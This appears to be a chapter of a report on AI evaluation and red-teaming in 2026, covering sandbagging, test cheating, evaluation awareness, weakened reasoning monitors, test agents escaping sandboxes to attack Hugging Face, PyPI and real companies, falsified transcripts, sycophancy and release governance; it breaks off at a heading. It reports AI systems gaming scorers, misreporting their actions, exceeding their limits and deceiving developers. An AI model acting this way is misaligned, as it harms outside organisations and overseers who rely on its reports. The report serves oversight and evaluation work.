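Most of the evidence on sandbagging comes from models that researchers told to do it, though an earlier study by Meinke and colleagues also found some frontier models strategically underperforming without being told to. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to sandbag, could do so undetected even by monitors designed to catch it. This doesn't show that Astra would sandbag unprompted, but it does mean that a low score from Astra on a dangerous-capability test needs support from other evidence.

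### Cheating on the test

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In UK AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model must find a hidden flag by hacking a particular simulated system. Some models searched the internet for the solution, attacked other systems or probed the scoring software. One tried to reach UK AISI's evaluation infrastructure from outside during a task that was accidentally impossible.

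All five models in the analysis cheated in some runs without being prompted to. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The true rates may be higher because UK AISI used an automated monitor that can miss cases. More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less than others, which suggests that the details of a company's training matter more than a model's ability.

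UK AISI also reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that to the best of its knowledge no model has successfully cheated on the tests behind those results. Reviewers cannot be certain they have found every successful cheat, and the work slows down evaluators who are already short of time.

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated too often for the cheating to be set aside. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that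 described the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the attempts as successes clearly exaggerates Sol's ability. Counting them as failures may understate it, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needs. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust.

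It nevertheless concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but because the outside test had failed, it was based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI itself supplied.

### More realistic tests

If models recognize tests because the scenarios look artificial, testers can try to make the scenarios more convincing. UK AISI has done this with scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (April 2026) reports that none of four Claude models sabotaged the research unprompted in 297 such scenarios.

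UK AISI also started the models partway through tasks in which another model had already begun sabotage. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, Sonnet 4.6 4%, Opus 4.6 3%, and Opus 4.7 never. When Mythos Preview continued sabotage that was discussed in the earlier reasoning attributed to it, its reasoning and its output to the user disagreed in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A model would rarely inherit another's half-finished sabotage in deployment, so these rates are less direct evidence about behavior there than the finding of no unprompted sabotage. That finding is limited too, because all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

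A realistic test can also seem fake to a model that has false beliefs about the world. Hobbhahn describes a test in which Apollo wanted an OpenAI o4-mini model to believe something about its successor. The model didn't accept that anything called o4 or o5 existed and insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5. Apollo had to change the story until the model found it plausible. This kind of work has made good tests take much longer to build.

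### Replaying real work

OpenAI tries to avoid invented scenarios by replaying real ones, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT conversations. Before releasing Astra, it took 54,218 tasks that employees had given its coding agent, Codex, and reran them with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Another model simulated the responses of the software tools. A monitor then looked for misconduct and flagged serious cases, such as deleting cloud data without approval, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

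Even here, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI puts more weight on a separate check, in which a judge model tried to pick the real run from a pair containing the original and Astra's replay. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time, not far from the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

When OpenAI excluded the tasks on which either model had mentioned being evaluated, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the difference, although unstated awareness could. The monitor judged misconduct from the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI's other tests found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misconduct than Sol's does. Astra may therefore have fewer flags partly because the monitor missed more of its misconduct. OpenAI also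 cautions that its employees' tasks differ from those of outside customers.

### Looking inside the model

A model's internal activity can show awareness of being tested even when its output doesn't mention it. Researchers often look for this awareness with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the numbers a model computes as it reads and writes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on six open models could separate test prompts from real ones in all six, scoring above 0.7 on the scale used by *EvalDetectBench*. This shows that the information is present, but the model may not be using it to decide how to behave.

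Researchers can test whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour by altering the model's internal activity, a technique called steering. When Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with things like fake or suspicious content, the model said less often that it was being tested, and its misaligned behaviour increased. This fits the idea that the model had been behaving better because it suspected a test. Hobbhahn thinks questions about causality remain. A pattern associated with suspicious content may well affect more than awareness of being tested.

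Steering has less consistent effects elsewhere. In one example from *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model refused a harmful request both before and after researchers suppressed its thoughts about testing. In another, the model began to comply after the same change. A third model complied when the researchers increased its awareness of being tested, perhaps because it took the request to be hypothetical. Testers therefore can't assume that reducing this awareness always gives a truer or more alarming result. Both probing and steering require access to a model's internals.

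### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning is easier to read than its internal activity and sometimes reveals its plans directly. In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called reading this reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

UK AISI's study of cheating shows how much this method can miss. Opus 4.7 left no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, according to The Decoder, because it decides how much to write at each step. Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. When asked afterwards, the models didn't reliably admit to what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time.

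*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a related criticism of Anthropic, arguing that the company underestimates the model's awareness of being tested, that monitoring misses thoughts a model never writes down, and that evaluators drawn largely from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions.

Newer models may be making the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that the model's "monitorability has decreased relative to GPT-5.6 Sol". In ordinary tests, Astra tended to write shorter reasoning that often left out the evidence a monitor needed. Most, but not all, of the gap closed when Astra wrote at greater length. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, a system card that also covers Mythos 5, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

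OpenAI also measured how well Astra can control its reasoning by asking it to follow rules such as writing only in lowercase. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra obeyed 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats this skill as an early warning that a model could learn to disguise its reasoning, although obeying a harmless rule isn't itself deception. OpenAI hasn't found out why Astra is better at this, but it is fairly confident that it didn't significantly reward or penalize the reasoning directly during training.

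Some findings are reassuring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. In a sabotage test, a specialized monitor with access to Astra's reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt, even though OpenAI had told Astra to conceal them. However, the company's production monitors sometimes failed to give such cases their most urgent rating. Monitoring actions is also much less useful against sandbagging, because a deliberately poor answer and an honest one may involve the same actions.

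Any attempt to train away test awareness or bad behaviour could hide it instead. Hobbhahn has this worry about every remedy proposed so far. METR praised OpenAI for not training Sol against its written reasoning, because such training would have put pressure on the model to conceal its intentions. METR also took some comfort from Sol's open misbehaviour, because a company that catches obvious cheating would probably also notice systematic attempts to gain power. It said it could become more worried if a later model showed far fewer faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

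Ten weeks later OpenAI released Astra, which had far fewer visible faults and less revealing reasoning. Better alignment could plausibly explain the drop in visible faults, and several of OpenAI's tests support that explanation. But METR thinks ordinary pre-release tests cannot rule out the more worrying explanation, because evaluators would need deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

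## Test environments that fail

In a hacking test, evaluators usually let the agent run commands in a sandbox (an isolated machine or part of one) and put the simulated target on another machine. Network rules limit what the agent can reach, and logs record what it does. Someone also has to be able to stop the test, but that only helps if they are watching or an alarm alerts them.

Evaluators often switch off safeguards when they test a model's hacking ability, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. The sandbox must then do alone what several layers of protection do together in ordinary use. It also has to contain a model whose abilities have not yet been measured. In 2026 several test environments failed to contain the models, which broke into the computers of real organisations.

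### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was using ExploitGym, the benchmark behind Astra's planted-flag test, to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. In the test, each agent was supposed to work alone and break into its target through one specified weakness.

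The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software from an internal package server that they all shared. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces the trouble with this server to 8 May, when an agent in training got a spreadsheet task that depended on files it couldn't reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through the server but failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had reached the internet through it. At about that time, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access.

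On 26 June agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the server. A security monitor raised an alert the next day, and the staff who investigated saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the server and took it down. Responders then discovered that the agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the server, closed the security hole the agents had used, and reported it to the server's developer. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

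Early the next morning, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw, and they soon had a new message board. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

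On 10 July an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on a public page. The next day agents used a malicious dataset to get into the company's systems. About 700 agents joined the attack. Within 13 hours of first running their own commands there, they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. They also copied private code and data.

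Many of the agents had started out with impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online, but METR and Redwood think they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags, but they expected the scorer to check how each agent had obtained its flag. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks without accessing Hugging Face.

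### Alerts that didn't stop the tests

Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but it didn't know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

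On 19 July OpenAI's security monitor flagged unusual activity inside the company. By then agents, including some running on another unreleased model, were attacking OpenAI's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and OpenAI realized that both companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public the next day.

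According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. People at OpenAI saw what the agents were doing in May and June, so better detection wouldn't have fixed two of the problems: the decision in June to let the run continue rested with on-call staff, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

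OpenAI is now extending its automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and evaluations. The monitoring used to concentrate on employees' coding agents. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Staff who receive a serious alert must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This rule is probably the more important change, because the people who received the alert in June let the run continue.

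The company also cut the test machines off from the package server, tightened their network rules and required stronger isolation. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

OpenAI points out that its products have protections the tests lacked. In preliminary experiments, the standard software and instructions for its coding agent Codex, which tell the model to stay within bounds, cut attacks on outside infrastructure by more than 99%. This is reassuring for customers, but the tests could probably have kept an instruction to leave other people's computers alone, even though measuring hacking ability requires removing filters.

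### Open connections in Irregular's environments

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Its staff reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and found three incidents, described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved environments from Irregular, the security firm that also measured Astra's hacking ability.

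Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online, so these agents could reach the internet without breaking out of anything. The instructions also didn't limit where Claude could look for the flag.

In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or operational data. In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python packages, and fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that company to go further into its systems. In a third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets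 and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic found all three within a day of starting its review in July, although the earliest incidents dated from April. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything.

In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident while collecting transcripts for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task. For the July review, Anthropic had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts from machines that were also online. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

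The company also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as simulated. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and added evidence that the environment was real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but generally kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the research model, it usually continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

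Anthropic now thinks the models tend to interpret evidence in ways that justify continuing and are willing to risk harm to finish a task. In a simulated version of the PyPI test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence of how often the newer models would attack a real target.

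Both explanations seem right. None of the attacks could have happened if the machines had been offline, and Irregular's environments were also involved in cases at Meta, Google and OpenAI. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI says its Irregular case was separate from the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls the Irregular cases a problem in the supply chain for evaluations. When several companies hire the same specialist, one wrong setting can affect all of them. But the open internet connection doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was a real company.

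An evaluator may need to give an agent live internet access to see how it behaves in realistic conditions. UK AISI deliberately did so in 122 runs that it reported on in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online during this testing. With live access, the evaluator can't rely on a closed connection as a safeguard and has to notice when the agent exceeds its assignment and stop it in time.

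### What the records can support

The companies took anywhere from days to months to discover these failures:

| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the company found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | 9 days from the start |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | About 3 months |
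| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

During those delays, the companies were collecting test results under conditions they misunderstood. ExploitGym is meant to show what one agent can do alone, but the agents on the message board shared tools, solutions and ways to cheat. A high score could therefore reflect the work of hundreds of agents. A low score could also mislead, because some agents sacrificed their own tasks to run experiments for the others. To correct the scores, anyone would need to know which agents had used the board and what they had learned from it.

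METR and Redwood worked from about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were missing small parts of the agents' activity, partly because machines had reset during the tests. At least 96 contained falsified records, in which the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the falsifications they found were small experiments, but METR couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board only after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it. METR thinks the agents are unlikely to have altered the messages but can't rule it out.

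OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless those logs differ from the transcripts OpenAI gave METR. An evaluator would want to find out whether they differ before relying on either.

Most transcripts were also too long for people to read in the time available, so METR and Redwood relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to review them. They said that it often adopted the point of view of the agent under review, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. Anthropic had a similar problem when it tested new monitors on its own incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. Another type, which watches actions as they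 happen and can block them, caught such behaviour reliably.

An agent's transcript therefore can't serve as the only record of its test. Evaluators also need network logs that the agent can't alter, and a record of which model snapshot they ran, what instructions it had and which safeguards were off. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators, after any serious incident, to determine the test conditions and which safeguards were active. That is much easier if the evaluators recorded these details beforehand.

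The network record has to show what the machines could actually reach. A file of intended settings would have listed Irregular's machines as offline, which both companies mistakenly believed for months.

### Remedies before and during a test

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow certain practices. Sandboxes should have no internet access by default, and evaluators should verify the configuration before every evaluation. Before testing begins, they should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Instructions should state which targets and actions are allowed. Anthropic recommends telling a model "You should not access the internet" rather than telling it that it has no access, which may be false. A monitor should follow each run and end it if the model goes outside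 its assignment.

Evaluators should also confirm that each task has a solution. This would have helped at OpenAI, where the unsolved tasks led to much of the search for ways to cheat. But this is hard to do for a hacking benchmark, because developers can't always tell whether a software flaw is exploitable. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be beaten in the intended way.

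Checks made before a test can go out of date, so evaluators need to repeat them whenever the environment changes, and each repeat should include a fresh attempt to break out. In July, OpenAI closed the route that had given agents control of the package server, but within a day of the restart the agents used a different flaw in the server to reach the internet. On 13 July they regained control of the server through yet another flaw. Testing only the old route would have found no problem, for much the same reason that a fixed list of old jailbreaks overstates how safe a model is.

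Anthropic's fourth incident is a good argument for a right to reopen old results. A contract between a company and its evaluator could require both to keep their records for a set period and let either one re-examine a past test when someone finds a fault. If the fault affected the score, they should correct or withdraw the score. Without such an agreement, an outside evaluator may be unable to recheck a result after its access to the model ends.

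### Stopping harm before release

None of these attacks required a public release. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, so a safety review done only before launch would never have examined it.

Some of the behaviour also began in training. OpenAI found that agents had received rewards for solutions they reached by tampering with their environment, which encouraged them to do it again. In one training run that contributed to the research model, this kind of probing became more frequent as training went on. The model had also trained while the first message board was available.

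Anthropic has tested more directly whether faulty training environments can have this effect, by training a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or could have. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked internal and outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. During a month-long freeze that began in April, Anthropic also flagged more than 10% of the environments in its regular training for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

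In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. Under this proposal, a company would have to justify the next stage of training before starting it, rather than continue until an alert gave it a reason to stop. The requirement would also cover models the company never plans to release.

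The argument's value would depend on who can reject it and how hard they look for gaps. On 7 July OpenAI could truthfully have written that its staff had found the flaw in the package server, blocked it and reported it to the developer. A reviewer who checked only those claims would probably have approved the restart.

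## From a tester's finding to the decision to release

A red-teamer's finding can get lost between the first report and the decision to release, even if nobody means to hide it. Staff may rate its severity too low, engineers may fix only part of the problem, or executives may decide that the reasons to launch outweigh it.

### Rating and repairing a fault

Testers can underrate a flaw because they haven't yet seen what it can do in combination with another. In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser and other software for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's specialists found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they combined the flaws with a prompt injection in an attack that worked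 about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on any website where the user had logged in. If the team had stopped at its first assessment, the flaws would probably have been given low priority. CAISI had received early access to the product, but it did this red-teaming on the version already in public use.

Companies also lack a common scale for severity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes one for jailbreaks, which the company is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners:

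| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or ordinary tools already give the same help | The jailbreak speeds up even an expert |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works across many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already online |

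This would improve on a bare label such as "medium". But as first published, the proposal had no rule for combining the four scores, and people could reasonably disagree about how serious a jailbreak is if it scores high on two and low on two. The scale also covers only jailbreaks, so it can't rate problems that involve no attacker, such as a model flattering its users or misreporting its own work.

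Engineers may then fix only the example in the report. The usual protection is regression testing, which means rerunning old attacks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model whose output it had kept out of training. This gives some idea of whether Astra learned a general lesson or only the examples it was trained on, though the list of prompts is still fixed.

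Repairs can also weaken over time. OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, and adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi credits the company for reporting this plainly but describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

Under OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone they designate acts on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. The board oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee and can reverse them.

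Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trust is a separate body that can elect a majority of the directors, so it can influence a decision through the board, but it doesn't approve each release.

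Google DeepMind relies on committees. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework assigned approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and gave three examples, joined by "and/or": its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. An outsider can't tell who would settle a disagreement between two of the councils, or whether one of them could stop a launch that the others supported.

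The people at the top of all three structures are also responsible for the company's commercial success. That doesn't make their decisions wrong, and somebody has to weigh a model's benefits against its risks. But a red-teamer who opposes a release has to persuade people who have commercial reasons to approve it. The formal procedures also focus on severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Faults outside those categories may be considered much less formally in a launch decision, as OpenAI found in April 2025.

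### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. A week later the company published an unusually detailed explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward signal to training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings tend to favour agreeable answers.

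The candidate model then went through OpenAI's normal review:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No failure that stopped the launch |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
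| Hands-on testing by staff | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |

None of the tests OpenAI required for a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work hadn't become part of the release process. Nobody explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them worried more about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had tests for hallucination and deception, but it mostly used them to track progress rather than to block a launch.

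OpenAI's automated tests and A/B results were good, but some experienced testers were uneasy. The company launched anyway and later admitted that "this was the wrong call". Willison (2025) considers OpenAI's decision to trust the test results over its experts the biggest mistake in the affair.

The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up ratings, which it had also used to train the model. If people reward flattery, training on their ratings makes the model more flattering, and the flattery then improves its test results. OpenAI acknowledges that the test lacked the right signals. A larger test of the same kind would probably have made the company more confident in the same mistake.

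OpenAI watched early use over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April could see that something was wrong. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A quick rollback limits the damage but doesn't help people who have already acted on the model's advice.

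The company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and undesirable personality traits as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also promised sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an early trial with volunteers. These changes are sensible, and the promise to act on qualitative evidence probably matters most, since no company can write a test in advance for every way a personality can go wrong. But that promise is hard to check from outside, because a company can always say that it considered its testers' doubts and found them unconvincing.

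### Claude Opus 4 and the final snapshot

Apollo Research gave Anthropic a much clearer warning about Claude Opus 4. Before the model's release in May 2025, Apollo tested an early snapshot in scenarios designed to reveal scheming. The snapshot deceived people more than any frontier model Apollo had studied before, and Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy it, either publicly or inside the company.

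Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later snapshot. The company explained that the early snapshot had followed harmful instructions in its system prompt far too readily, and that further training had largely fixed this. The warning appears to have worked, since Anthropic didn't release the snapshot Apollo had warned about, although some headlines implied otherwise.

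But Anthropic didn't ask Apollo to repeat the assessment on the final model. Its reasons were that Apollo's findings had closely matched its own and that the early results already justified substantial changes. These are fair reasons to trust Anthropic's tests to detect the original problem, but weaker reasons to believe the repair worked, because only Anthropic checked its own repair. A second assessment might have taken Apollo only a few days, and readers would have learned much more from it.

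### Grok

The failures of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, are harder to trace to any test. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologized and blamed a change to the software around the underlying language model, not the model itself. The company said the change had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok likely to echo extremist posts by other users.

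If that is right, even thorough red-teaming of the model would have missed the fault, because it came from a later change to the product. Such a change needs its own test before it goes live. xAI had good reason to know this. Two months earlier, after Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company had blamed an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt and promised stricter review. In its July explanation, xAI didn't describe what tests, if any, the new change had gone through.

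In January 2026, users of X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women and in some cases children, into sexualized pictures, and it complied on a large scale. xAI first limited the feature to paying subscribers and later said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing. The abuse was foreseeable, since a reporter for The Verge had shown five months earlier that Grok's video tool would produce undressed clips of Taylor Swift. The public record doesn't show whether xAI's testers never tried such requests, or tried them and somebody decided that the risk was acceptable. These two failures would call for very different remedies.

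### GPT-6 Astra and results that arrive late

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability in its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI was expanding its safety tests and pausing internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a frontier company slowing a model specifically over its cyber capabilities.

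The attack on Hugging Face had also influenced the decision. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both the attack and Astra's early results as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI later explained that it had paused some training for two weeks and held back the largest reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. When it released Astra in September, it kept the full hacking capabilities from ordinary customers. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release at its Critical level. The capability tests therefore affected the release, though they delayed it by weeks at most.

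Tests of Astra's conduct had a less visible effect. Before the release, UK AISI ran the model through simulated hacking exercises with its cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed a supply chain attack, tampering with software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The targets of these attacks were outside the scope of the exercise. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

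Astra also often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. It sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A tester would have rated Astra the most careful of the three models by counting requests for permission, but the worst by counting completed attacks.

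This is more than twice the rate in UK AISI's exercise with the apparently accidental internet access, so the figure evidently depends on the set-up or on what counts as an attack. UK AISI says Astra might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, though the model may have recognized that it was in one. UK AISI also says OpenAI's standard safeguards should block this behaviour.

UK AISI published the study on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling Astra out. Gooding points out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the system card described independent findings of this kind at launch, while the main announcement left them out. A careful reader of the very long system card could have learned of the risk on the first day, so the delay doesn't mean that OpenAI concealed the problem. But most customers read announcements, and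 they didn't have UK AISI's full account of its methods and limits until the study came out.

UK AISI had also measured how well Astra can control its written reasoning, but at launch it hadn't finished testing whether the model could evade monitors while working as an agent. OpenAI says this in the system card and reports that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing during some of UK AISI's long exercises. OpenAI had its own monitoring results when it approved the release, but it didn't have the results of the unfinished independent tests.

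Some results will always come late because the tests take so long. On 1 December, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both took over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra and 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra. A median GPT-6 Astra run would have taken more than half of the three days Apollo had for its tests. By December, customers had been using GPT-6 Astra for three months and GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks.

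UK AISI warns against reading too much into this result as well. Nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. OpenAI had already rated both models Critical, so earlier publication might not have changed either release, but it could have helped the organisations that run such networks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the results by advising those organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

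### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

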